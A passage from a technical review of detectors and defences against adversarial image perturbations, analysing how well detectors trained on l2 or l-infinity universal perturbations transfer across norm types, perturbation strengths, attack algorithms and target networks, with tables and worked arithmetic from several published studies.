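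Changing the target network is a closer comparison because it changes the perturbation but not the clean images. The researchers trained the detector on perturbations made for VGG-16 and tested it on perturbations made for GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, using three face databases. Accuracy was at least 98.5% in five of the six tests. In the sixth, with CaffeNet perturbations on MEDS, it was 93.8%, and the detector missed nearly 10% of the perturbed images.

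In the tests across attacks, detectors were trained on one of six attacks and tested on another, using per-image perturbations on MNIST's handwritten digits. Accuracy was close to 100% in 20 of the 30 pairings and never fell below 88%. A detector trained on the fast gradient sign method scored only 88.4% on FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Swapping the two attacks raised accuracy to 99.6%.

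None of these is described as testing a change of norm. Wang and colleagues write the limit on a perturbation as ‖δ‖ < ε without specifying the norm, and their main text does not specify it for the individual attacks either.

In the MNIST tests, detectors trained on each of the other five attacks caught between 77% and 79% of perturbations from Square, an attack based on random search. The detectors' lack of training on Square may not fully explain the misses. Square was also one of the few attacks with a detection rate short of nearly 100% when Wang and colleagues trained a single detector on a mixture of 15 attacks, so it may simply be harder to detect than the others. Similarly, if a detector trained on l2 perturbations does badly on l-infinity ones, the l-infinity perturbations may be harder to detect. Running the same test on a detector trained on l-infinity perturbations would help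 show whether the change of norm caused the poor result.

### Comparing two networks

Ruan and Dai (2018), in *TwinNet*, detect universal perturbations with a second network instead of an SVM. This network, the shadow classifier, shares the target network's feature layers but has its own final layers. They train these final layers on both clean and perturbed images, giving each clean image the label that the target network assigns to its perturbed version. The shadow classifier thus learns to classify every image as if it carried the perturbation.

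The two networks should agree only when the image is perturbed, because the target network then makes the mistake that the shadow classifier has learned to make. The detector calculates the cosine similarity between their class probabilities and flags the image if it exceeds 0.45.

Ruan and Dai tested detection for six target networks on a ten-class version of ImageNet. They detected 66.6% to 76.8% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 6.0% to 6.5% of clean ones, so accuracy would be 80% to 85% on a test set with equal numbers of each. This is well below the accuracy of Goel and Moulin's two better detectors, even though Ruan and Dai trained and tested on the same perturbation. The fooling ratios they list for the undefended networks exactly match the l-infinity results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which indicates that Ruan and Dai used l-infinity perturbations.

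The paper also reports that TwinNet cut the fooling ratio for GoogLeNet from 78.9% to 26.7%. But the second number is 100% minus the hit rate of 73.3%, so all missed images are treated as fooled, including any whose label the perturbation did not change.

When Ruan and Dai tested the GoogLeNet version on perturbations made for the other five networks, the hit rate ranged from 58.8% for VGG-F to 76.5% for VGG-16. The detector caught the VGG-16 perturbation more often than the GoogLeNet perturbation it was trained on.

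### Why a same-norm test cannot predict the cross-norm result

High same-norm accuracy shows that a detector's features can separate one type of perturbation from one collection of images. It also shows that the false alarm rate F is low, and F will stay the same if only the perturbations change. The hit rate on the other norm type could be anything from 0 to 100%, so on a half-perturbed test set the cross-norm accuracy must satisfy

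$$\frac{1-F}{2} \le \text{accuracy} \le 1-\frac{F}{2}$$

For TwinNet on GoogLeNet, with a false alarm rate of 6.06%, this allows anything from 47% to 97%.

A more accurate detector is not necessarily a safer choice. Suppose a detector can use two independent features, A and B, which each follow a standard normal distribution on clean images. Familiar perturbations raise both features by 4, while unfamiliar ones raise only A. Each detector below has its threshold halfway between the average for clean images and the average for images with familiar perturbations.

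| Detector uses | Accuracy on familiar perturbations | Accuracy on unfamiliar perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| B only | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| A + B | 99.8% | 74.9% |

The first two detectors are indistinguishable in a same-norm test. The third is the most accurate in that test, and training would favour it because both features help detect the familiar perturbations. But its accuracy falls by 25 points on the unfamiliar type, while the accuracy of the detector that uses only A does not fall.

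## Training on one norm and testing on the other

Akhtar and colleagues trained six detectors, one for each combination of three target networks and two perturbation norms (l2 and l-infinity), and tested each detector on both norms. When each detector was tested on the norm it wasn't trained on, two lost more than 13 points of accuracy, two lost about six, one lost almost nothing, and one did better than on its training norm.

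### How the test worked

The researchers tested the detectors on 10,000 photographs and, for each target network, five real perturbations of each norm type, all new to the detectors. They built test sets under two protocols. Protocol A uses all 10,000 images and adds a randomly chosen test perturbation to each one with probability one half. It represents an attacker who does not know whether the target network would have classified the clean image correctly. Protocol B keeps only the images that the target network classifies correctly without a perturbation, about 6,900 for GoogLeNet, and perturbs half of those in the same way.

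The choice of protocol changes the detector's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but it has a larger effect on the accuracy of the final labels. Protocol A includes images that the target network misclassifies even without a perturbation, so the defence's score rises when rectification happens to correct one of them. Under Protocol B, the defence can only lose correct labels. For GoogLeNet with l2 perturbations in both training and testing, the defence kept 97.4% of the network's clean accuracy under Protocol A and 94.8% under Protocol B.

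### Six detectors on two norm types

The table gives detection accuracy under Protocol A.

| Target network | Trained on | Same-norm accuracy | Cross-norm accuracy | Change in points | Perturbed images missed in the cross-norm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | l2 | 94.6% | 81.3% | −13.3 | 26.6–37.4% |
| CaffeNet | l2 | 98.1% | 97.9% | −0.2 | 0.4–4.2% |
| VGG-F | l2 | 92.5% | 98.1% | +5.6 | 0–3.8% |
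| GoogLeNet | l-infinity | 98.5% | 92.4% | −6.1 | 12.2–15.2% |
| CaffeNet | l-infinity | 97.8% | 84.2% | −13.6 | 27.2–31.6% |
| VGG-F | l-infinity | 98.6% | 92.5% | −6.1 | 12.2–15.0% |

The paper does not give the miss rates in the last column, but the error rates put limits on them. When half the images carry a perturbation, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to twice the error rate. For GoogLeNet's l2-trained detector, the sum is 10.8% in the same-norm test and 37.4% in the cross-norm test. If the false alarm rate is the same in both tests, it cannot exceed 10.8%, so the detector must miss at least 26.6% of the images with l-infinity perturbations. Under the same assumption, the hit rate falls by 26.6 points, twice the loss of accuracy. For CaffeNet's l-infinity-trained detector, it falls by 27.2 points.

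The same arithmetic shows that VGG-F's l2-trained detector was not very good at detecting l2 perturbations, the type it was trained on. It missed between 11.2% and 15.0% of images with l2 perturbations, but at most 3.8% of images with l-infinity perturbations.

Testing one detector on both types of perturbation keeps its rectifying network, SVM and false alarm rate fixed, so only the perturbations change. For VGG-F, the l-infinity-trained detector scores 98.6% on l-infinity perturbations and 92.5% on l2 perturbations, a drop of 6.1 points. Akhtar and colleagues group their results by the type of test perturbation, which makes it easier to compare two detectors on the same perturbations. That comparison can hide or exaggerate the effect of the norm, because the two detectors have different rectifying networks, different SVMs and probably different false alarm rates. On VGG-F's l2 perturbations,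 for example, the l2-trained detector also scores 92.5%, so comparing the two detectors shows no drop.

With about 10,000 test images, CaffeNet's loss of 0.2 points is within sampling error, while the other five changes are far outside it. The test used only five perturbations, which is a more serious limitation. Suppose a detector missed every image with one perturbation and 8% of images with each of the other four. Its overall miss rate would be about 26%, close to the lower limit for GoogLeNet, and most of the misses would come from a single perturbation. Akhtar and colleagues do not report accuracy for each perturbation, and they describe only one trained detector for each combination of network and norm type. A different set of five perturbations could therefore have given noticeably different results.

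### Do weaker perturbations explain the losses?

Akhtar and colleagues found that their l2-trained detectors caught l-infinity perturbations very well for CaffeNet and VGG-F but not for GoogLeNet. The l2 norms of the l-infinity perturbations averaged about 2,400 for GoogLeNet and 2,850 for the other two networks. They think the lower norm made GoogLeNet's perturbations harder to detect, and they attribute the difference to GoogLeNet's architecture and decision boundaries.

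If energy were the main factor, a detector should do worse on perturbations weaker than those it trained on and better on stronger ones.

| Detector | l2 norm in training | l2 norm in the cross-norm test | Change in norm | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, l-infinity-trained | 2,400 | 2,000 | −17% | −6.1 |
| CaffeNet, l-infinity-trained | 2,850 | 2,000 | −30% | −13.6 |
| VGG-F, l-infinity-trained | 2,850 | 2,000 | −30% | −6.1 |
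| GoogLeNet, l2-trained | 2,000 | 2,400 | +20% | −13.3 |
| CaffeNet, l2-trained | 2,000 | 2,850 | +43% | −0.2 |
| VGG-F, l2-trained | 2,000 | 2,850 | +43% | +5.6 |

The three l-infinity-trained detectors fit this prediction, since all of them lose accuracy on weaker perturbations. Akhtar and colleagues' training data may have added to the effect. They kept a synthetic l-infinity perturbation only if its l2 norm was at least the average for the real ones, so the detectors were trained on few weak patterns. Energy does not explain the size of the losses, however, because CaffeNet's and VGG-F's perturbations weakened by the same amount, but CaffeNet's detector lost more than twice as much accuracy.

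VGG-F's l2-trained detector also fits, because it is more accurate on stronger perturbations. CaffeNet's is harder to judge because it missed at most 3.8% of perturbations of the type it was trained on, so even much stronger ones could have raised its accuracy by no more than 1.9 points.

The misses by GoogLeNet's l2-trained detector in the cross-norm test must have more to do with what it had learned than with the weakness of the l-infinity perturbations. Those perturbations were weaker than CaffeNet's, but this detector had never seen CaffeNet's. It had trained on perturbations with an l2 norm of 2,000, so the test perturbations, with an l2 norm of 2,400, should have been easier for it to catch. They were not hard to detect in general either, since GoogLeNet's l-infinity-trained detector, which has the same design, was 98.5% accurate on them and missed at most 3.0%. The l2-trained detector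 missed at least eight times as many.

The results in both directions make it possible to separate these two effects, at least roughly. Suppose that for a given network, an unfamiliar norm type costs any detector m points of accuracy, and that l-infinity perturbations are g points easier to detect than l2 perturbations, whichever type the detector trained on. Then

$$\text{loss of the l2-trained detector} = m - g$$

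$$\text{loss of the l-infinity-trained detector} = m + g$$

so m is the average of the two losses and g is half the difference between them.

| Target network | Cost of an unfamiliar norm type, m | Advantage of l-infinity perturbations, g |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 9.7 | −3.6 |
| CaffeNet | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| VGG-F | 0.3 | 5.9 |

Unfamiliarity barely lowers accuracy for VGG-F. Both of its detectors catch l-infinity perturbations more easily, as the energy explanation predicts. For CaffeNet the two effects are about equal, so they cancel for one detector and add up for the other. Unfamiliarity is clearly the larger effect only for GoogLeNet. These figures are approximate, because the effects cannot simply add up as accuracy nears 100%. But they suggest that Akhtar and colleagues are right about part of the pattern. Energy helps to explain why l-infinity perturbations are easier to detect for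 two networks and not for the third, but it doesn't explain why unfamiliarity matters so much more for GoogLeNet than for VGG-F.

A later experiment gives another reason to doubt that energy explains the largest losses. Goel and Moulin trained their own version of this detector, then scaled the perturbations down without changing their shape. At a 5% false alarm rate, the hit rate stayed high over a wide range of strengths. Switching from l-infinity to l2 perturbations reduces the norm by only 17% for GoogLeNet and 30% for CaffeNet. If Akhtar and colleagues' detectors detect weaker perturbations equally well, a 30% reduction would not lower CaffeNet's hit rate by 27 points. The comparison is indirect, though. Goel and Moulin used perturbations aimed at chosen labels, did not test CaffeNet or VGG-F in this way, and may have tested the detector on the perturbations it trained on.

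### A difference in shape

The alternative explanation is that perturbations of the two norm types differ in shape, and some detectors learned features specific to one type. Clipping to an l-infinity limit spreads a perturbation's energy more evenly over the pixels than rescaling to an l2 limit does.

Shape alone cannot explain the results either, because it would make every detector do worse on the unfamiliar type, and VGG-F's l2-trained detector does better. Shape and energy together fit more of the pattern. For the l-infinity-trained detectors, both factors make detection harder, because the new perturbations are unfamiliar and weaker. For the l2-trained detectors, the new perturbations are unfamiliar but stronger. An extra 20% of norm might be too little to make up for the unfamiliar shape of GoogLeNet's l-infinity perturbations, while an extra 43% might be enough for CaffeNet's and VGG-F's.

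Such a balance is possible in the template model from detection theory. There, a perturbation 20% stronger than the familiar type is still harder to detect if its cosine with the template is below 0.83, and one 43% stronger is harder to detect if its cosine is below 0.70. If strength after whitening grew in proportion to the pixel norm, any cosine between these values would lower the hit rate for GoogLeNet and raise it for the other two. The actual detector does not work by matching a template, so this is only an illustration. The model also doesn't explain the difference between CaffeNet and VGG-F, whose perturbations have the same average norms.

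The detector's loss of accuracy on the unfamiliar norm seems to come from the SVM rather than the rectifying network. When Akhtar and colleagues rectified every image, GoogLeNet's l2-trained rectifying network kept 97.0% of the clean accuracy in the same-norm test and 93.8% in the cross-norm test, a much smaller loss than the detector's. The l-infinity-trained rectifying network did better on the unfamiliar type (97.1%) than on the familiar one (95.6%), although the detector attached to it lost 6.1 points. The rectifying networks were therefore still useful against unfamiliar perturbations, but the residuals they removed probably differed in strength or in spread over frequencies from those used to train the SVM.

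An easy way to separate the two factors would be to multiply GoogLeNet's l-infinity perturbations by 0.83, which would lower their l2 norm to 2,000 without changing their shape. If the l2-trained detector still missed more than a quarter of them, energy could not explain the misses. Akhtar and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Final labels that are too accurate

The defence rate is the target network's accuracy with the whole defence in place, as a percentage of its accuracy on clean images. Detector errors should lower it, because a missed perturbation reaches the target network unrectified. When GoogLeNet's l2-trained defence is tested on the other norm, detection accuracy falls from 94.6% to 81.3%, but the defence rate falls only from 97.4% to 94.3%. This is still higher than the 93.8% achieved by rectifying every image without a detector.

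This is surprising because missed images are so costly. Let c be the accuracy lost by rectifying a clean image and b the accuracy gained by rectifying a perturbed one, both as percentages of clean accuracy. If the detector's errors fall on typical images, then using it instead of rectifying everything changes the defence rate by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-F)\,c - M\,b\big]$$

where F is the false alarm rate and M is the miss rate. The detector helps by leaving clean images alone and does harm by leaving perturbed images unrectified.

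The published figures give estimates of both c and b. Akhtar, Liu and Mian report in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations (Supplementary material)* that GoogLeNet classified 69.3% of clean images correctly and 66.0% of rectified images with l2 perturbations, or 95.2% of its clean accuracy. The average over clean and perturbed images was 97.0% of clean accuracy, so the figure for rectified clean images must be about 98.8%, which makes c about 1.2%. For l-infinity perturbations, the figure is about 88.8% with the same rectifying network and 24.3% without it, so b is about 64.5%.

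With these values, the detector improves the final labels only if it misses fewer than about 2% of perturbed images. It appears to miss between 26.6% and 37.4% of them. That should lower the defence rate to between 82% and 86%, but the reported rate is at least eight points higher.

Milder perturbations would not explain the discrepancy. Borkar and colleagues computed their own l-infinity perturbations for GoogLeNet and found that they reduced its accuracy from 68.6% to 26.0%, a smaller drop than Akhtar and colleagues' results imply. Using 26.0% as the accuracy on missed images still gives a defence rate of at most 88%. The same discrepancy arises for CaffeNet's l-infinity-trained defence, with a calculated rate of about 86% at best and a reported rate of 93.6%. It also arises when VGG-F's l2-trained defence is tested on l2 perturbations, so the change of norm cannot be the whole cause.

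One possible explanation is that the detector mostly misses images for which rectification makes no difference. Protocol A includes many such images. GoogLeNet misclassifies about 31% of the test images even when they are clean, and rectification rarely corrects these errors. GoogLeNet also classifies some images correctly despite the perturbation. Fine texture in a photograph, for example, might hide the perturbation from both the detector and the network.

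Protocol B tests this explanation, because it leaves out every image that the target network misclassifies when clean. The results are similar, with a detection accuracy of 81.2% and a defence rate of 91.6%. These figures imply that the detector misses at least 26.8% of perturbed images, but that no more than 16.8% of perturbed images end up with a wrong label. Even if rectification worked on every image the detector caught, at least 37% of the missed images would need to have kept their correct label despite the perturbation. If rectification failed on caught images as often as on perturbed images in general, that share would have to be more than half. Among all perturbed images in this test, only 21% to 25% kept their correct label. The explanation therefore requires the detector to be much more likely to miss a perturbed image when the perturbation fails to fool GoogLeNet. This is possible,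 but Akhtar and colleagues present no evidence for it.

Another possibility is that most of the errors are false alarms, which barely lower the defence rate. If the detector caught every perturbed image and flagged 37.4% of clean ones, its accuracy would be 81.3% and the expected defence rate would be 94.2%, almost exactly the reported figure. But the same detector cannot have raised so many false alarms in the same-norm test, where its errors add up to only 10.8%. For the false alarm rate to rise, something other than the perturbations must have changed between the tests. This could happen if the researchers rescaled the SVM's features using averages from each test set, or chose a new threshold for each test. The paper mentions neither. If something like this happened, the hit rate did not fall by 27 points, and part of the loss in accuracy comes from the testing procedure, not the norm.

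The published numbers could also contain an error, or the detection accuracy and the defence rate could come from different runs. For VGG-F with l-infinity perturbations in both training and testing, the paper gives a Protocol B defence rate of 87.9%, while the supplement gives 90.1% for what appears to be the same test. This difference is too small to explain a gap of eight points or more.

Neither the paper nor the supplement gives separate hit and false alarm rates, which would probably show how much of the loss in detection accuracy comes from missed perturbations. *TwinNet*, published in the same year as the final version of the paper, lists both rates for every network it tests. The reported accuracy losses still hold, but converting them into missed perturbations requires assuming that the false alarm rate stayed the same.

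The defence rate is a poor guide to how well a detector works on a new norm. The 97.5% success rate in the preprint's abstract matches the result for GoogLeNet's defence when it was trained on l-infinity perturbations and tested on l2 ones. In that test, the detector's accuracy was 92.4%, 6.1 points lower than on l-infinity perturbations, but the defence rate was 1.1 points higher.

### Changing the network instead of the norm

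Akhtar and colleagues also kept the norm type the same and tested each defence on perturbations made for a different network. They report results only for the final labels, not the detector's accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the Protocol A defence rate for l2 perturbations, followed by the rate for l-infinity perturbations.

| Defence trained for | VGG-F perturbations | CaffeNet perturbations | GoogLeNet perturbations |
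|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 95.5%, 92.2% | 94.8%, 93.5% | 88.3%, 88.4% |
| CaffeNet | 91.5%, 88.9% | 96.2%, 95.2% | 87.3%, 85.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.4%, 74.8% | 77.3%, 73.8% | 97.4%, 96.4% |

A new target network appears to harm the final labels more than a new norm type does. Changing the norm never lowers the defence rate by more than 3.2 points. The defences for CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have similar architectures, work well on each other's perturbations, but GoogLeNet's defence does much worse on both, with a loss of up to 22.6 points.

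Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the defence transfers between networks to the extent that the perturbations do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original experiments support this. Their l-infinity perturbation for CaffeNet changed 74.0% of VGG-F's labels, and the one for VGG-F changed 71.8% of CaffeNet's. The perturbation for GoogLeNet changed only 46.2% of VGG-F's labels and 43.8% of CaffeNet's.

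The detector also seems to contribute more in these tests. In the test with CaffeNet's l-infinity perturbations, the defence trained for VGG-F kept 85.7% of the clean accuracy when it rectified every image and 93.5% when it rectified only the images the detector flagged. A gain that large suggests that the rectifying network considerably damages clean images when used with a network it was not trained with, so avoiding false alarms becomes much more important.

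## Changes of norm and strength in tests of other defences

When Akhtar and colleagues switched the norm type, the changes in their six detectors' accuracy ranged from a 13.6-point loss to a 5.6-point gain. Tests of other defences show a similarly wide range. Many of these tests are hard to interpret because the attacker often changes the perturbation's strength or the algorithm that computes it along with the norm.

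### A detector inside the target network

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a layer of the target network. The detector takes that layer's activations and outputs a probability that the image is perturbed. They froze the target network, made a perturbed copy of every training image, and trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals. They computed each perturbation for a single image and did not use universal perturbations.

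They used five attacks. The "fast" attack takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient g of the network's loss. The two iterative attacks take several smaller steps of size α and return to the permitted set after each one:

$$x_{n+1}=\text{Clip}\big(x_n+\alpha\,\text{sign}(g_n)\big) \qquad\qquad x_{n+1}=\text{Project}\left(x_n+\alpha\,\frac{g_n}{\|g_n\|_2}\right)$$

The l-infinity version is on the left and the l2 version on the right. The other two attacks were the l2 and l-infinity versions of DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes and so makes very small perturbations.

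The two iterative attacks differ at every step, because one uses only the signs of the gradient and the other uses the gradient itself. The difference between norm types should therefore be larger here than in Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, where only the projection differed.

On CIFAR-10, contrary to that expectation, detectors trained on the l2 version of an attack worked well on the l-infinity version, and vice versa. The target network was a 32-layer residual network, and for each attack the researchers used the smallest perturbation limit that pushed the network's accuracy below 30%.

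The results were quite different on ten ImageNet classes, with VGG-16 as the target network. Each row of the table is a detector, and each column is an attack used to test it. Half the test images were perturbed.

| Trained on | Fast (l-infinity) | Iterative l-infinity | DeepFool l-infinity | Iterative l2 | DeepFool l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (l-infinity) | 89% | 84% | 80% | 66% | 61% |
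| Iterative l-infinity | 88% | 87% | 83% | 74% | 66% |
| Iterative l2 | 63% | 61% | 69% | 90% | 78% |
| DeepFool l-infinity | 89% | 89% | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| DeepFool l2 | 84% | 81% | 83% | 88% | 85% |

The detector trained on the iterative l2 attack lost 29 percentage points of accuracy when tested on the l-infinity version, and the detector trained on the l-infinity version lost 13 points on the l2 attack. Both losses are far too large to be sampling error, even with only 500 clean images in the test set. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, the l2-trained detector must have missed between 58% and 78% of the images with iterative l-infinity perturbations.

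In the first three rows, the attack's norm mattered more than its algorithm. The detectors trained on the fast and iterative l-infinity attacks scored at least 80% on every l-infinity attack and at most 74% on either l2 attack. The detector trained on the iterative l2 attack did better on both l2 attacks than on any l-infinity attack.

Strength probably does not explain these losses. The limits for the iterative attacks were 2 for the l-infinity norm and 800 for the l2 norm. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 2 gives an l2 norm of 776, so the two attacks had nearly the same maximum l2 norm, which makes this experiment one of the better tests of the effect of norm type. However, the paper does not give the step size for the l2 attack on ImageNet, so it is unclear how close the perturbations came to the limit.

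As before, the losses can be split into a part due to unfamiliarity and a part due to the difference in difficulty. By this split, unfamiliarity accounts for an average loss of 21 points, and the l-infinity perturbations are about 8 points harder to detect. Akhtar and colleagues' results for GoogLeNet follow the same pattern with smaller numbers, but their results for CaffeNet and VGG-F do not.

The DeepFool detectors were much less sensitive to the norm. The l2 version lost only 2 points on l-infinity DeepFool perturbations, the l-infinity version lost 10 points on l2 ones, and neither scored below 81% on any attack. This may be because DeepFool's perturbations are small, so a detector has to learn fainter traces that larger perturbations also contain.

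But this advantage did not hold on CIFAR-10, where the DeepFool detectors worked poorly on other attacks and the iterative detectors worked fairly well on DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The two experiments used different images and target networks, and the CIFAR-10 detectors were trained with 45,000 original images instead of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also attached the DeepFool detectors to a later layer than the others.

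### Training on weak or strong perturbations

Metzen and colleagues also tested detectors on the same attack with a different limit on perturbation size. On both datasets, detectors trained on weak perturbations worked well on stronger ones, but detectors trained on strong perturbations worked less well on weaker ones.

We can see why in a simple model where a detector's score follows a standard normal distribution on clean images, a weak perturbation raises the score by 2, and a strong one raises it by 4. Training puts the threshold halfway between the average scores for clean images and for the training perturbations.

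| Trained on | Threshold | False alarm rate | Accuracy on weak perturbations | Accuracy on strong perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak perturbations | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| Strong perturbations | 2 | 2.3% | 73.9% | 97.7% |

The detector trained on weak perturbations gains 8 points when the perturbations get stronger. The detector trained on strong perturbations loses 24 points when they get weaker, because half the weak perturbations fall below its threshold. The first detector is more reliable across strengths, but it has seven times as many false alarms. In this model the detectors differ only in their thresholds, so a defender could turn one into the other without retraining. Real detectors may also learn different features from weak and strong perturbations.

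A detector can fail to learn when its training perturbations are very weak. With an l2 limit of 400 on ImageNet, the detector trained on the iterative l2 attack did no better than guessing. But a detector trained with a limit of 1,200 was 78% accurate on the same weak perturbations, so they were detectable. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the training procedure got stuck in a poor solution.

They call an attack "stronger" if it fools the target network while being harder to detect. They conclude that detectors transfer best from stronger attacks to weaker ones, which for a single attack usually means training on small perturbations and testing on large ones.

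Detection also improves with strength in some quite different systems. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares the outputs of two models given the same image. As the perturbation limit rose from 1/255 to 16/255, the outputs disagreed more and the attacks became easier to detect.

### Patterns and patches

*Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) presents HyperNeuron, a detector that flags images that produce unusually high activations in the target network. A universal perturbation must affect the network strongly, whatever else is in the picture, to change the label of most images, and this effect tends to show up in the hidden layers.

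The detector monitors one layer. The layer's output is a set of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned feature responds at every position in the image. HyperNeuron reduces map j to a single number, A, which is either the mean or the standard deviation of its values. It then compares this number with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same quantity over 50,000 clean training images:

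$$z_j(x)=\frac{A_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The score is the average of the largest z-values, such as the top 1%. The detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold chosen to give a certain false alarm rate on clean images.

The defender sets the baseline and the threshold without using perturbed images, but also has to choose the layer, the statistic and the percentage of z-values to average. Co and colleagues made these choices by testing the detector on sample attacks. For l-infinity patterns on ResNet50, the best choice was the mean in a block about halfway through the network's 16 residual blocks. For adversarial patches, it was the standard deviation in the last block.

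A patch replaces part of the image and is limited in area. This limit is a version of the l0 norm, which counts changed pixels. Patches therefore show what happens when the limit changes drastically.

The table shows average results with each threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. An attack counts as successful if the image passes the detector and the network mislabels it, even if the network would have mislabelled the image without the attack.

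| | No detector | Setting for patterns | Setting for patches | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity patterns: success rate | 80.3% | 14.4% | 78.9% | 13.5% |
| Patches: success rate | 88.7% | 86.6% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Clean images accepted and labelled correctly | 76.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 72.9% |

Each setting was nearly useless against the other type of attack. Flagging an image whenever either setting detected an attack stopped most attacks of both types, but lowered performance on clean images by 3.2 percentage points. Running both settings added 0.86 milliseconds of processing per image.

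Accuracy on clean images falls by less than the false alarm rate, partly because the network already mislabels about 24% of them, and rejecting those does not lower the last row. A 5% false alarm rate on correctly labelled images would still have lowered accuracy by 3.8 points in each setting, but the actual drops were 2.6 and 2.0 points. Either the detector was more likely to flag images that the network mislabelled, or the false alarm rate on the test images was below 5%.

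Co and colleagues think patches are easier to detect in the last layers because those layers contain the higher-level features that a patch relies on to work after being moved, rotated or resized. The choice of statistic may matter too. Suppose a feature map has 100 positions, all with the same value. Raising every value by 1 raises the mean by 1 and leaves the standard deviation at zero. Raising 16 of the values by 3, as a patch might, raises the mean by only 0.48 but the standard deviation by 1.1. The two settings differ in both layer and statistic, so the table cannot show which matters more.

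The patches also came from a different algorithm than the patterns and could change individual pixels much more. The experiment therefore changed the norm, strength and algorithm together. It did not include l2 perturbations. It does show that a detector can depend heavily on the type of attack even when its baseline comes only from clean images.

Among the l-infinity patterns, those that fooled the network more often were generally easier to detect. Co and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a perturbed image scores higher than a clean one. One pattern with a limit of 8 caused errors on 83.5% of images and had an AUC of 0.95. Patterns with smaller limits had lower AUCs but also caused fewer errors.

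### Rectifying stronger perturbations

Borkar and colleagues compared the rectifying network with a defence of their own, feature regeneration. Instead of cleaning the image, it inserts small trained units into up to six layers of the target network. Each unit rewrites half of its layer's feature maps, chosen because they are the most vulnerable to perturbations. The choice relies on a bound:

$$\|e\|_\infty \le \|W\|_1\,\|r\|_p$$

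Here r is the perturbation that reaches the layer, W contains the weights of one filter, and e is the resulting change in that filter's map. Filters with a large l1 norm can pass on more of the perturbation, so the units rewrite those filters' maps. The bound holds for p = 1, 2 and infinity, so the defence selects the same maps whichever norm the attacker limits. But the bound is very loose for a typical l2 perturbation, and the units still have to learn their corrections from examples.

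All the examples in this test were l-infinity perturbations. The table gives accuracy on a half-perturbed test set as a percentage of accuracy on clean images, the same measure as Akhtar and colleagues' defence rate. In each cell, the first figure is for l-infinity test perturbations with a limit of 10, and the second is for l2 perturbations with a limit of 2,000.

| Target network | No defence | Rectifying network with detector | Feature regeneration |
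|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 59.6%, 67.7% | 95.2%, 93.6% | 97.6%, 96.4% |
| VGG-F | 62.8%, 67.1% | 92.2%, 90.0% | 96.7%, 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.1%, 68.2% | 96.4%, 97.5% | 97.0%, 91.2% |
| VGG-16 | 68.1%, 69.7% | 69.0%, 83.5% | 96.3%, 87.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.0%, 70.9% | 83.4%, 86.8% | 98.2%, 92.6% |

The rectifying-network figures for the first three networks are identical to those Akhtar and colleagues had already published, so they do not count as a replication. The new evidence comes from VGG-16 and ResNet-152, where the rectifying network did better on the unfamiliar norm type, by 14.5 and 3.4 points respectively. Feature regeneration did worse on the unfamiliar type for all five networks, by between 0.6 and 8.7 points.

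Borkar and colleagues then raised the l-infinity limit for CaffeNet while leaving both defences as they were.

| l-infinity limit | No defence | Rectifying network with detector | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 55.5% | 89.6% |
| 25 | 51.9% | 52.6% | 85.4% |

The fall in the third column is more serious than it looks, because half the test images are clean and a network that mislabelled every perturbed image would still score about 50%. A score of 95.2% means accuracy on the perturbed half was at least 90% of clean accuracy. At a limit of 15, it was at most about 30%, compared with 9% for the undefended network. Feature regeneration still kept more than 70% at a limit of 25, where the perturbations were visible.

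The size of the first drop is uncertain because the 95.2% matches the figure in Akhtar and colleagues' paper, while the scores at higher limits are new. A difference in the perturbations or the test procedure may have contributed to the drop. But at a limit of 15, the rectifying network was only 6 points better than no defence, and at 25 it made almost no difference.

This need not contradict a remark by Akhtar and colleagues that their detector catches stronger perturbations more easily, because a large perturbation may be easy to detect and still be too large for the rectifying network to undo. They made the remark while discussing attackers who use access to the rectifying network to compute stronger perturbations.

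Borkar and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final labels, so their results do not test the remark. At limits above 10, this accuracy was almost the same with and without the detector, which could happen at many different hit rates. If the remark is right, a defender facing strong perturbations would do better to reject flagged images than to classify their rectified copies.

### Changing only the algorithm

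Borkar and colleagues also tried universal attacks that neither defence had trained on, again with an l-infinity limit of 10. For CaffeNet, the rectifying network without its detector scored 72.9% on fast feature fool, 66.0% on perturbations from a generative network called NAG, and 73.2% on Khrulkov and Oseledets' singular-vector perturbations, compared with 93.6% on the attack it had trained on. Changing the norm had lowered its score by only 1.4 points.

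The undefended network scored 81.5% on the singular-vector perturbations, so rectifying the images made the results worse. Feature regeneration scored 91.4% on them. Singular-vector perturbations have more energy than CaffeNet's usual l-infinity perturbations, so perturbations with the same limit can differ in strength.

A small change to an attack algorithm can greatly affect detection. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) tested eight detectors on per-image attacks against CLIP, all with an l-infinity limit of 3/255. Two of the attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, use the same search procedure and differ only in the loss function they maximise. The table gives the hit rates of four detectors on successful attacks, with thresholds intended to keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.1%.

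| Detector | What it uses | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | activations from three layers | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| TTP | the effect of padding the image | 99.8% | 59.1% |
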